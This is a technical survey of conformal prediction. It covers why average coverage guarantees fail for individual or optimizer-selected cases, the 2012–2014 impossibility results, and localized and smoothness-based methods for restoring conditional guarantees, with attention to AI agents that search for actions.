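# Assumptions that make uncertainty guarantees hold for individual and selected cases

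## What an uncertainty guarantee promises, and for which cases

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's single best guess into a set of plausible outcomes, with a known limit on how often the set misses the truth. Suppose a model forecasts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 mmHg. A conformal method replaces that number with a range, perhaps 7 to 17, with a stated error rate such as 5%. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form in 1998. Much of the current interest comes from machine learning, because the methods need no assumptions about the model and so work even with a neural network that nobody can analyse.

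The error rate is an average over cases, though. The rate may be very different for a patient who cares about one forecast, or for an AI agent (a system that chooses its own actions) that seeks out particular situations. Guarantees for these individual or selected cases need extra assumptions. Researchers have proposed several, ranging from the assumption that the world varies smoothly to the assumption that an agent records the probabilities of its own actions. Some are less believable than others for an agent that seeks out new situations.

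### Split conformal prediction

Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the most practical variant, split conformal prediction, in 2002. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in essentially these steps:

1. Fit a model f on one part of the data, then leave it alone.
2. Choose a score s(x, y), a number that is large when outcome y fits the model's prediction for input x badly. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|. For labels it can be minus the probability that the model gives to y. Compute the score on n fresh cases with known outcomes, the calibration data.
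3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest, where α is the permitted miscoverage rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q̂.
4. For a new input x, form the prediction set C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂}. With the absolute error as score, this is the interval f(x) ± q̂.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.05, q̂ is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 5 mmHg, every patient's range is the forecast plus or minus 5 mmHg. With fewer than 19 calibration patients, the formula gives a rank higher than n. The convention is then to set q̂ to infinity, which makes the prediction set valid but useless because it contains every possible outcome.

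The proof that this works uses only ranks. It requires the n calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Because the model was final before any of these n+1 cases came in, their scores are exchangeable too. The new case's score can't be computed until its outcome is known, but it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n+1 (with ties broken at random). The new outcome lies in the prediction set whenever its score has rank k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ or lower. This has probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α. If ties never occur, the coverage is exactly k/(n+1), at most 1/(n+1) above the target.

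The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces large scores and therefore wide sets. The guarantee no longer holds if the scores come from the same data that trained the model, because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so q̂ is too small.

The probability in the proof is taken over both the calibration data and the new case, but a hospital calibrates once and keeps using the result. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the long-run coverage after one calibration follows a Beta distribution centred on about 1−α, with variance close to α(1−α)/(n+2), where n is the number of calibration cases. At α = 0.05, this gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration cases and 0.7 with 999. More calibration data reduces this variation but does not correct uneven coverage across inputs.

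### Marginal, conditional and selection-conditional guarantees

Write X for the input and Y for the outcome of a new case. Split conformal prediction delivers a marginal guarantee, which averages over inputs and calibration data:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

A conditional guarantee fixes the input and demands the same coverage there:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

A weaker conditional version applies to groups instead of single inputs, and requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α for every group G on a stated list. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional guarantees with a doctor who gives each patient a 95% range for the effect of a drug. Under the marginal guarantee, the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage among older patients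 is far enough above 95% to keep the overall rate at 95%.

The remaining kind concerns cases that somebody, or some program, has picked out. Let S be the set of new cases that a rule selects after looking at the calibration data and the new inputs. A selection-conditional guarantee for case j is

P(Y_j ∈ C(X_j) | j ∈ S) ≥ 1 − α.

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) shows that the conditional guarantee, coverage at every input, implies coverage after selection if the cases are independent and the selection rule uses only the new inputs. The implication can fail if the rule also uses the calibration data, for instance if it selects cases only when an unlucky calibration draw has made the prediction sets too small. The marginal guarantee implies neither of these stronger guarantees.

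The same guarantees can be stated for any loss L between 0 and 1, not only for whether a prediction set misses the outcome. For example, L could be 1 if an action causes harm and 0 if it does not. The marginal guarantee becomes E[L] ≤ α, the conditional one E[L | X = x] ≤ α, and the selection-conditional one E[L | selected] ≤ α. Conformal risk control, which generalizes split conformal prediction, provides the marginal guarantee by tuning a caution setting λ, such as how readily a system declines to act. It uses the smallest λ at which the average loss on the n calibration cases is at most α − (1−α)/n. This is equivalent to adding the new case to the average with the worst possible loss, 1, and requiring the result to be at most α. The method requires that more caution never increase the loss. When caution means declining to act, this is plausible in many settings but false in some, such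 as a medical emergency.

### An example: all the errors in 5% of inputs

Suppose the prediction set contains the outcome for every input except those in a region B, which holds 5% of inputs. The miscoverage rate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the marginal guarantee holds at α = 0.05. But if an agent always picks its cases from B, the prediction set misses the outcome every time.

*Dual-Frontier* (2026), a paper on when an agent can trust its learned model of the world, gives the same construction for a general α but does not claim that split conformal prediction would output such sets. It can do so, for example, when every case outside B has score 0, every case inside B has score 1, and 999 cases are used for calibration. Then q̂ is the 950th smallest score, which equals 0 whenever 49 or fewer of the calibration cases come from B. This happens in about half of all calibration draws if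 B contains 5% of inputs, and in more than 90% of draws if B contains 4%. In each of these draws, the sets fail for all cases in B and only those cases.

If a rule fixed in advance picks out a share δ of ordinary cases, the miscoverage rate among them can be as high as α/δ, but no higher. This limit is 10% for a region holding half of all inputs and 100% for B.

### The optimizer's curse

Optimization pushes the agent into B rather than into some harmless 5% of inputs. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

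Their simplest example has three options, each worth zero, and estimates with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With four options it averages 1.03, and with ten, 1.54. Comparing more options therefore increases the average disappointment. The disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ in value, because the highest estimate then usually belongs to the best option, and when the errors are positively correlated.

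Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a brief proof for any number of options. Let V_i be the estimate and μ_i the true value of option i, let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because b is truly best, and the right one holds because w has the highest estimate. The last term averages zero because the estimate of any option chosen without looking at the estimates is unbiased. So the winner's overestimate, V_w − μ_w, averages zero or more.

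The curse distorts the number attached to a choice, but it does not make the choice itself bad. With three equal options, for example, no choice is bad. A safety guarantee is also a number attached to a choice, so the curse can distort it too.

The errors in an agent's learned model are also unlikely to be spread evenly over its options. Suppose the model badly overrates actions in B. If the agent considers 10 candidate actions drawn at random from ordinary cases, the chance that at least one lies in B is 40%. With 100 candidates it is above 99%, and if the overrating is large enough, the agent chooses a candidate from B. Considering more candidates therefore makes the average guarantee less relevant to what the agent does. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which develops a calibration method for agents, identifies this bias toward overrated actions as the central difficulty when decisions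 maximize an estimated value.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) measured how coverage changes when an optimizer selects the cases. On two benchmarks, Methane and Williams-Otto, an optimizer searched for the best decision subject to a learned approximation of a constraint, with a 90% split conformal margin added for safety. The experiment compared coverage at random held-out inputs, at the decisions returned for 100 random objectives, and at control inputs, which were random inputs just as close to the edge of the constraint that the optimizer had not chosen. The margin held on random inputs but did very little for the returned decisions. The loss of coverage was concentrated at the returned decisions and not at the controls, so a general weakness of the margin near the edge does not explain it.

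Milder selection can do similar damage. Jin and Ren cite a drug-discovery dataset in which the promising compounds were those whose prediction set contained only the label "active". The nominal miscoverage rate was 1%, and more than 30% of those sets were wrong. The rank argument shows where the protection went. A new score is equally likely to hold any rank as long as nobody has chosen the case. Once a rule has picked it, high ranks can become likelier, while the calibration scores still come from cases that no rule has picked. (If the selection rule is known, newer methods can correct for it.)

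### Structural assumptions and three tests

Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically, by combining each one with a prior judgement of how good such options tend to be and choosing based on the results. This removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects by asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, a question that also applies well beyond decision analysis.

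A structural assumption is a claim, beyond exchangeability, about how the world or the source of new cases is organized. It lets outcomes in some cases count as evidence about others. Examples are "similar patients respond similarly" and "the agent stays close to the situations in the calibration data." Proofs from 2012 to 2014 established that no method can give useful conditional guarantees for continuous inputs under every possible distribution, so some such assumption is unavoidable. These assumptions differ a lot in quality, and three tests help to tell them apart.

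One question is how much the assumption restricts the world. The more possibilities it excludes, the more the guarantee depends on the assumption happening to be true. The answer can change with the setting. Exchangeability is a weak assumption for a clinic that samples its patients at random, but a strong one for an agent whose actions change what it encounters next.

Assumptions also differ in whether we can check them with data. Angelopoulos and colleagues draw the same dataset twice, once with a smooth curve behind it and once with a curve that has a tall spike at a single input. Both curves fit because no observation falls where the spike is. A narrow enough spike could sit between the observations in a dataset of any size, so we cannot confirm smoothness from the data. We can, however, check an assumption about the probability with which an agent chose its last action, because a log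 can record that probability.

Protecting groups takes more calibration data or larger prediction sets. Barber and colleagues calculate what the bluntest approach requires, which is to tighten the marginal guarantee until it protects every sufficiently large group. To secure 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least 10% of patients, the doctor would have to issue 99.5% ranges to everyone. Protecting region B, which holds 5% of inputs, takes 99.75% sets, and the smallest calibration set that can rule anything out grows from 19 cases to 399. Even then, an agent that settled in a region holding 1% of inputs could be wrong a quarter of the time.

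## 2012–2014: the proof that some assumption is needed

Protecting a smaller region requires a tighter marginal guarantee and therefore larger prediction sets. For a single input value with probability zero, the marginal miscoverage rate would have to be zero, which only the set of all outcomes can ensure. Two papers proved in 2012 that no method can do better without some assumption about the data distribution. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gave the first version of the result, which appeared in a journal in 2014. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gave a more exact statement a few months after the first version.

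### The theorem

Both results concern input values with no probability mass, which are values that the next case has zero probability of matching exactly. If body weight varies continuously, for example, any exact weight, such as 71.3052… kg, has no mass. Blood type A does have mass, because the next case has a positive chance of having it.

Suppose outcomes are real numbers and a method meets the conditional guarantee under every distribution of inputs and outcomes. Vovk proved that the method's prediction set then has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. Its expected length is therefore also infinite, which is how Barber and colleagues later stated the result.

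If the outcome is one of finitely many labels, each label belongs to the set with probability at least 1 − α. With ten possible diagnoses and α = 0.05, the set contains at least 9.5 of them on average. A safety system might use the labels "harm" and "no harm" and act only when its set excludes "harm". At almost every input that individually has probability zero, the system can then act at most 5% of the time, however safe the action is.

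Angelopoulos and colleagues give a sharper modern form. If the inputs have no mass at single values, then

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every outcome y.

The probability here is over the data that the method uses. For example, x could be one patient's full record and y a fall in blood pressure of 4,000 mmHg, which is physically impossible. A method with 95% conditional coverage under every distribution must include y in this patient's prediction set for at least 95% of datasets. Even if we tell the method that outcomes lie in a limited range, its sets will fill at least 95% of that range on average.

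A method that ignores the data, returning the set of all outcomes with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise, does equally well. It has exactly 1 − α coverage at every input, so the bound cannot be raised above 1 − α. Lei and Wasserman originally stated in their lemma that the prediction set has infinite length with probability 1, which this method contradicts. Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, traced the error to a step that treats coverage as holding for each dataset separately, when the guarantee only holds on average over datasets.

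The theorem implies that a method whose conditional guarantee holds for every distribution gives useless sets even for well-behaved ones, as long as no single input value has positive probability. Such a method cannot adapt by giving narrow sets for smooth distributions and wide sets for others. If a method gives finite intervals more than 5% of the time at typical inputs under one distribution without such point masses, its 95% conditional guarantee must fail under another distribution. Split conformal prediction gives finite intervals whenever it has enough calibration data, so it cannot have this guarantee for every distribution.

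### The proof

The argument compares the real world with an invented one that no one can tell apart from it using the data. It considers a fixed outcome y and a method that uses n cases.

1. Choose a small neighbourhood N around the input of interest, holding a share ε of all inputs. Because no single input has mass, ε can be as small as we like.
2. Invent a world in which inputs occur exactly as often as in the real one, and outcomes outside N follow the same distribution. Inside N, the outcome is always y.
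3. Apply the guarantee to the invented world. The only possible outcome inside N is y, so the method must include y in its sets there with probability at least 1 − α.
4. Turn a real dataset into an invented one by changing the outcome of every case in N to y. If no case lies in N, nothing changes, and the method returns the same sets in both worlds. The chance that at least one of n cases lies in N is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most nε.
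5. In the real world, therefore, the method includes y at almost every input in N with probability at least 1 − α − nε. Letting ε shrink to zero leaves 1 − α.

Cutting the whole input space into such neighbourhoods extends the conclusion to almost every input.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a neighbourhood N that contains one in a million inputs, the chance of any observation in N is about 0.1%. The other 99.9% of datasets contain nothing to distinguish normal outcomes in N from absurd ones. If the method covers the absurd outcome 95% of the time in the invented world, it must therefore cover it at least 94.9% of the time in the real one.

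The published proofs alter the distribution in different ways. Lei and Wasserman, and Vovk for numerical outcomes, spread the outcomes in N evenly over an enormous interval, so that any set with good coverage must be enormous too. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead add a tiny probability ε of drawing the pair (x, y). This changes the input distribution slightly, but the bound then holds at every input, including those that never occur in the real world.

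The last step is to get from "each outcome is probably in the set" to "the set is probably infinitely long". Suppose α = 0.05, and consider a window of outcomes of length a + b. On average, the set misses at most 5% of this window. A set of length a or less would miss at least b of it. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, the chance of a set this short is at most 0.05 × (a + b)/b. For a = 100 mmHg and b = 10,000 mmHg this is 5.05%, and it falls towards 5% as b grows. This holds for every a, so the set has finite length at most 5% of the time.

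### Inputs with positive mass

The theorem excludes inputs that have positive probability mass, and Vovk explains why it must. If many cases share the same input, a method can calibrate on those cases alone. The rank argument for split conformal prediction then gives coverage at that input, and with enough such cases the prediction set can be narrow. Step 1 of the proof fails for such an input because the probability of its neighbourhood cannot shrink below the input's own mass.

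The problem remains for digital records with so many fields that they hardly ever repeat, even though a computer stores only finitely many values and every record that can occur therefore has positive probability mass. For an input with mass p, the same proof gives an infinite set with probability at least 1 − α − np. If one patient in 10,000 has a given input, the set for that input is infinite at least 85% of the time when n = 1,000 and α = 0.05. The input has to appear often enough in the data, and at this error rate a method that calibrates on one input alone needs at least 19 cases with it to give a finite set.

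Zaffran and colleagues state a stronger bound, with p√(n+1) in place of np, but it cannot hold in general. For a million cases and p = 1/10,000, it would make the set infinite at least 85% of the time. But about 100 cases would share the input, and split conformal prediction on those cases gives a finite set with valid coverage. The version with np does not have this problem and supports their main conclusion that conditional guarantees are uninformative for events that are rare in the data.

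### Why more data, better models and known inputs do not help

More data shrinks the neighbourhood where coverage can fail but doesn't eliminate it. With a million cases instead of 1,000, we can choose a neighbourhood holding one in a billion inputs, and the chance that any of the cases falls there is again 0.1%. However, Lei and Wasserman constructed a method whose coverage approaches the target at every input as the data grow, provided the outcome distribution varies smoothly. Without such a condition, no sample size is large enough for a user to know that coverage is adequate everywhere.

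A better model doesn't help either, because the theorem covers every procedure that turns data into sets, including one built on the best neural network available. The data used to train the network also count towards n. But if the model is correct, sets based on it can have the right coverage at each input. Vovk mentions the classical case, in which outcomes follow a linear model with normally distributed errors and useful conditional intervals exist. The guarantee then depends on the model being correct, even at inputs where nobody has observed an outcome.

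Improving the model is still worthwhile. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that conformal prediction with a suitable score approaches conditional coverage when the model's assumptions hold and the model learns the true distribution. If those assumptions fail, the marginal guarantee still holds as long as the cases are exchangeable, but it ensures coverage only on average across cases.

Knowing the input distribution does not remove the need for an assumption. The invented world in the proof has exactly the same input distribution as the real one, so an engineer who knew the precise frequency of every situation would still not know what happens in N. Engineers can often collect unlimited inputs without outcomes, or generate them in a simulator, but learning how outcomes depend on inputs requires observed outcomes or an assumption.

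### Why an optimizer makes the theorem matter

If new cases arrive at random, bad predictions confined to one in a million inputs do little damage, because the marginal guarantee already allows for many more errors than that. A doctor could reasonably ignore the theorem and worry about larger groups of patients.

An optimizer can't be treated like a random patient. If an agent considers a million candidate actions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, the chance that at least one lies in the pocket is 63%, compared with 0.1% for the 1,000 calibration cases. This imbalance is hard to avoid because the agent only has to run its model to consider a candidate, whereas each calibration case requires a real outcome. If a candidate lies in the pocket and the model overrates it by enough, the agent picks it, which is an instance of the optimizer's curse. An agent that follows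 the slope of its model's estimates uphill may reach the pocket with far fewer than a million evaluations.

The theorem shows that a finite dataset cannot rule out such pockets, but it does not prove that a given system has them. The risk depends on how the model fails in practice and how hard the agent searches.

Selection can also exploit uneven coverage when the distribution is smooth. Lei and Wasserman consider an input and an outcome that are independent, each with a standard normal distribution. The smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs is a disc around the origin with a radius of about 2.15. If we read prediction sets off this disc, inputs near zero get about 97% coverage, while inputs beyond ±2.15, roughly 3% of the total, get an empty set and so no coverage. The marginal guarantee still holds, but an agent that selects only these extreme inputs would have a prediction set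 that misses the outcome every time.

Vovk found a milder version in real data. He calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages at a nominal error rate of 5% and averaged the error rates over eight random splits of the data. The filter's error rate was 2.9% for messages with many dollar signs and 6.7% for those with few. It was 3.6% for legitimate mail and 9.1% for spam, so the relevant rate against spammers is 9.1%. Vovk could fix the gap between spam and legitimate mail by calibrating separately on each type, because both types were common and he knew in advance which distinction mattered.

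### What an assumption has to do

To restore a useful guarantee, an assumption must either block a step of the proof or replace the demand for coverage at every input with a weaker one. A plausible assumption may do neither. Zaffran and colleagues studied prediction from inputs with missing fields and asked for coverage given each pattern of missingness. They first assumed only that the pattern is unrelated to the values in the fields. Rare patterns still got uninformative sets, because the pattern might carry its own information about the outcome. They also tried assuming only that the pattern has no bearing on the outcome once the complete input is known. This failed too, because inputs with a rare pattern might be unusual in other ways. With both assumptions together, their method had a valid guarantee and gave finite intervals in simulations.

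The most direct way to block the proof is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions. This rules out the invented world of step 2 and makes cases near an input evidence about that input. But someone has to specify how similar the distributions are. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) cites a classical result on a related problem, estimating the average outcome at an input. Statisticians can build narrow intervals for this average if they know how smoothly it varies with the input, but they cannot get the same widths if they have to learn the smoothness from the data.

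The proof fails at step 1 if inputs have positive probability, as they naturally do when only a few inputs are possible. Otherwise, a user can divide the inputs into groups in advance and ask for coverage in each group. Lei and Wasserman proposed this for small cells of similar inputs and called it "local validity". The guarantee is still an average within each cell, so all the errors may fall in one part of the cell. The groups must also come from a limited list, since Barber and colleagues proved in 2019 that protecting every group above a minimum size requires prediction sets about as large as those from a stricter marginal guarantee.

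Guaranteeing coverage for a richer collection of groups requires more data. Areces, Cheng and colleagues proved in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* (2024) that the worst-case coverage error over a collection of groups shrinks no faster than √(d/n), where n is the sample size and d is the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its groups can separate in every possible way. Doubling d therefore requires about twice as much data for the same accuracy. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) accordingly lists group guarantees among the partial ways around the impossibility result.

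Another approach leaves the pocket in place and limits how far the distribution of new cases can shift. If no input becomes more than ten times likelier than it was during calibration, a pocket that had a probability of one in a million then has a probability of at most ten in a million now. An engineer can enforce such a limit by keeping the agent close to a trusted base policy. An engineer who knows the exact density ratio between the new and calibration distributions can also reweight the calibration data to match the new distribution. Both methods give a guarantee only on average over the new distribution, so single inputs remain unprotected.

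Finally, a user may know how the cases were chosen. If a program selects the compounds with the highest predicted activity, we can find the calibration compounds it would have selected in the same situation and compare the chosen compounds with those. An agent that draws its actions at random can provide similar knowledge by recording the probability of each action. These probabilities give the exact density ratio for the agent's choices in a given context, but they can't be used to determine how often the outside world will produce that context.

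## 2014–2026: assuming that nearby inputs behave alike

The idea that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions needs numbers before it can support a guarantee. Hölder smoothness supplies them by limiting how fast a distribution can change as the input moves. Let F(t | u) be the probability that a case with input u has a score of at most t. The score distribution is Hölder smooth if there are constants L > 0 and β between 0 and 1 such that

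|F(t | u) − F(t | u′)| ≤ L‖u − u′‖^β for all inputs u and u′ and every t,

where ‖u − u′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Suppose the only input is body weight, with β = 1 and L = 0.01 per kilogram. If the forecast is within 5 mmHg for 95% of patients who weigh 70 kg, it must be within 5 mmHg for at least 93% of those who weigh 72 kg. A smaller β allows sharper changes over short distances. The condition applies to scores, so outcomes themselves may vary steeply as long as the model keeps up with them.

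This rules out the distribution constructed in the impossibility proof, because the score distribution would have to jump at the edge of the altered neighbourhood, which no finite L allows. Coverage can still fail in a region, but for a fixed threshold it cannot fall from 95% to zero over a distance shorter than (0.95/L)^(1/β). If inputs are reasonably common everywhere, a region of that width contains at least some fixed share of them, and a large enough calibration set will include inputs from that region.

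### From cells to weighted neighbourhoods

In their 2014 result, which assumes smoothness, Lei and Wasserman calibrated separately within small cells of similar inputs. The threshold for an input near the edge of a cell therefore depends on cases at the far side of that cell, but not on closer cases in neighboring cells.

*Conformal prediction with localization* (Guan, 2019) centred the neighbourhood on the new input instead. The later version, *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021), gives each calibration case a weight that shrinks with its distance from the new input, at a rate set by a bandwidth h. The threshold is a quantile of the weighted scores.

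Using the 95% quantile of the weighted scores as the threshold can give coverage far below 95%, even on average over inputs. Guan proves this with an example. In its ten-dimensional version, about 49% of cases lie at a central point, where the model is always exactly right. The others are spread evenly over 20 outer points, where the model makes errors. The neighbourhood of each outer point contains that point and the centre, and the central cases outnumber the outer point's own cases by 19 to 1. About 95% of the scores in the neighbourhood are therefore zero, so the threshold is close to zero. The sets then miss almost every outcome at the outer points, and overall coverage falls to 49%.

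Guan repairs this by adjusting the quantile level until the marginal guarantee holds again. Under smoothness, coverage at each input also approaches the target as the number of cases grows without limit, provided the bandwidth shrinks slowly enough that neighbourhoods keep gaining cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues comment that conditional guarantees for this method are hard to establish and need strong technical conditions.

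Guan tested the method on simulated data with one input, 1,000 training cases, 1,000 calibration cases and a 95% coverage target. When the noise varied with the input like a sine curve, ordinary conformal intervals had an average length of 2.77, and localized ones 2.27. When the noise was constant, localization did not shorten the intervals (3.86 against 3.81). At the smallest bandwidth in the sine-curve setting, 23% of the intervals were infinite because too few calibration cases lay near the new input. Guan leaves open whether this is a defect, but an infinite interval is a useful warning for an agent that declines to act when its prediction set is uninformative.

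### Drawing the centre at random

Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, found a simpler way to restore the marginal guarantee. Their method, randomly-localized conformal prediction, is easiest to follow when all cases within distance h count equally and the rest count for nothing:

1. For a new input x, draw a random centre x̃ uniformly from the ball of radius h around x.
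2. Collect the k calibration cases whose inputs lie within h of x̃.
3. Take the ⌈(1−α)(k+1)⌉-th smallest of their scores as the threshold, or infinity if that rank exceeds k.
4. Return every outcome whose score at x is at most the threshold.

At α = 0.05, a finite set again requires at least 19 cases, but now all of them must be local.

The random centre x̃ makes the new case exchangeable with its neighbours. Given only x̃, the new input could be anywhere in the window, with the same distribution as the calibration inputs there, so the rank argument for split conformal prediction applies inside the window. If the window were centred on x instead, the new input would always be exactly in the middle, while the calibration inputs would be scattered around it. Other weightings, such as a bell curve, also work, because weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known density ratio. However,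 two identical patients can receive different intervals, because each gets a separate random centre.

The method also has a local guarantee that doesn't require the scores to be smooth. Among new inputs in a ball of radius r, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the share of the ball's inputs that lie within 2h of its surface. For evenly spread inputs in d dimensions, this share is 1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d. If h is r/100, the guaranteed coverage falls by 2 percentage points in one dimension and by 18 in ten. Like coverage within a cell, though, this guarantee holds only on average over the ball.

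Hore and Barber prove a similar result for new cases that come from a different input distribution, even when the density ratio is unknown. With the equal-weight window, coverage falls by at most h times the steepest slope of that ratio. An agent that concentrates on a narrow range of inputs creates a steep ratio. Suppose calibration inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the agent's inputs form a triangular peak 0.1 wide. The steepest slope is then 400, and keeping this bound to 4 percentage points requires h = 0.0001. Putting an average of 19 calibration cases in such a window takes about 95,000 cases in total.

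In their one-dimensional simulations, with 2,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, the randomized method kept the correct average coverage at every bandwidth. Weighting without correction gave too much or too little coverage, depending on the bandwidth. Interval width followed the local noise at small bandwidths and was nearly constant at large ones. Even at small bandwidths, the intervals were too wide at the extremes of the input distribution, probably because few cases lay there.

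### A bound for finite data

Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, combined the randomized method with Hölder smoothness to bound the error at individual inputs. They also assume that the score has a bounded density and that the input density is at least p_min > 0 throughout the input space. For a given centre and a large enough calibration set, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, for every input x within h of the centre:

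|coverage at x − (1 − α)| ≤ C · [ h^β + √(ln(4/δ) / (n·p_min·h^d)) + ln(4/δ) / (n·p_min·h^d) ].

Here n is the number of calibration cases, d is the dimension of the input, and C depends on L and other constants but not on n, h or δ.

The term h^β is the bias from using neighbours instead of cases at x itself. Two points in a window of radius h are at most 2h apart, so their score distributions differ by at most L(2h)^β. More data reduces this bias only if the window also shrinks.

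The other two terms measure the error from having few neighbours. Up to a constant, n·p_min·h^d is the smallest expected number of calibration cases in a window, since a window's volume is proportional to h^d. The square-root term is the usual sampling error, which halves when the local sample quadruples. The last term matters only when the local sample is very small.

A wider window increases the bias and reduces the sampling error. Balancing the two gives a bandwidth of n^(−1/(2β+d)) and an error of n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to constants and logarithmic factors.

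The bound covers every input near the centre at once, so it still applies if an agent studies the calibration data and picks the worst input in the window. Replacing δ with δ/K extends the bound to a list of K centres. Even with 10¹² centres, ln(4/δ) rises only from 4.4 to 32 at δ = 0.05, so the local sample has to grow about sevenfold. If the assumptions hold, letting an optimizer choose among neighbourhoods therefore takes relatively little extra data compared with what is needed to fill the neighbourhoods in the first place.

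Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, had already derived a related bound. They split the coverage error at an input into three parts: error in learning the score, sampling error in calibration, and the mismatch between the threshold that would give the target coverage at that input and the one that calibration estimates. For the randomized method with a fixed score, the learning error is zero, the calibration error is about (n·h^d)^(−1/2), and the mismatch is about h when β = 1. This gives the same rate as Conrad and colleagues. But Min and colleagues average over calibration sets, whereas Conrad and colleagues' later bound holds for all but a share δ of individual sets.

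Conrad and colleagues checked the rate in a one-dimensional simulation with a cusp of known sharpness in the middle of the input range. They drew 300 calibration sets per setting and measured how quickly the coverage error at the cusp fell as n grew. For β = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the fitted exponents were −0.285, −0.320 and −0.325, against predictions of −0.250, −0.300 and −0.333. The agreement is good, but the experiment set the bandwidth using the true β, which a real user would not know.

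### What the assumption costs in data

Setting n^(−β/(2β+d)) equal to a target error and solving for n gives n = error^(−(2 + d/β)). For β = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Input dimension | Calibration cases for an error of 0.1 | Calibration cases for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 8 × 10³ |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

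An error of 0.1 means that a nominal 95% set might cover only 85% at some inputs. Keeping the error to that level takes roughly 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.1. In one dimension, a window of that size holds about a tenth of all inputs, so 1,000 cases are enough. In ten dimensions it holds about one in 10¹⁰, so the total rises to 10¹². An agent recording one real outcome per second would need more than 30,000 years to collect that many.

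These figures are optimistic because the constants can be large. In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L = β = 1, the target is 90% and δ = 0.05. With the explicit constants in the proof by Conrad and colleagues, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 then takes about 25 million calibration cases, not 1,000. But the proof is very cautious. With 1,000 cases and h = 0.1, a typical window holds about 200 of them, and the Beta distribution for split conformal prediction then gives coverage a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points.

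Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets*, proved that the worst-case coverage error shrinks no faster than (ln n / n)^(β/(2β+d)) when the outcome density has smoothness β ≥ 1. This holds for every procedure whose sets exceed the smallest possible size by at most a fixed constant. Some limit on size is necessary for the result, because oversized sets that ignore the data can have almost no coverage error.

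Ohn also constructed a method that reaches this limit. It first fits a density model to propose prediction sets, then estimates how often the outcomes of nearby inputs fall inside them. The coverage error shrinks at the optimal rate even if the density model is a badly trained neural network, although the sets may then be larger than necessary. With standard split calibration of such density-based sets, the error can shrink more slowly, because the rate depends on the dimension of the input plus that of the outcome. For ten input variables and one outcome, an error of 0.1 would then require 10¹³ cases instead of 10¹².

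A stronger smoothness assumption reduces the number of cases needed. In Ohn's setting β can exceed 1, which means that the density also has derivatives that change gradually. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 10⁴ cases for β = 5, compared with 10²² for β = 0.5 in the original condition. But choosing β = 5 requires the user to believe that the first four derivatives exist and that the fourth changes at a limited rate everywhere.

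### Learned features and learned scores

Arguably, few problems have as many relevant dimensions as they have inputs. A patient's record may contain hundreds of fields, only three of which affect the forecast's accuracy, and a neural network might learn which three. Guan's theory allows for this by letting the user choose the measure of distance. If distance depends on a single feature, neighbourhoods fill with data as quickly as they would in one dimension.

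Guan tested a learned distance on samples of 5,000 cases from a dataset of Facebook posts with 53 features. With a 95% coverage target, localization cut the average interval length from 1.12 to 0.66 on cases where every method gave a finite interval. Average coverage stayed at 95%. Guan did not measure coverage at individual inputs.

The choice of distance is also an assumption. If two inputs are at distance zero, the Hölder condition requires them to have identical score distributions. Leaving a feature out of the distance therefore means assuming that it has no effect on the model's errors, even at values that never occurred in the data. A network can easily learn to ignore a feature because it hardly varied during training, and an agent that seeks out new situations may be the first to vary it.

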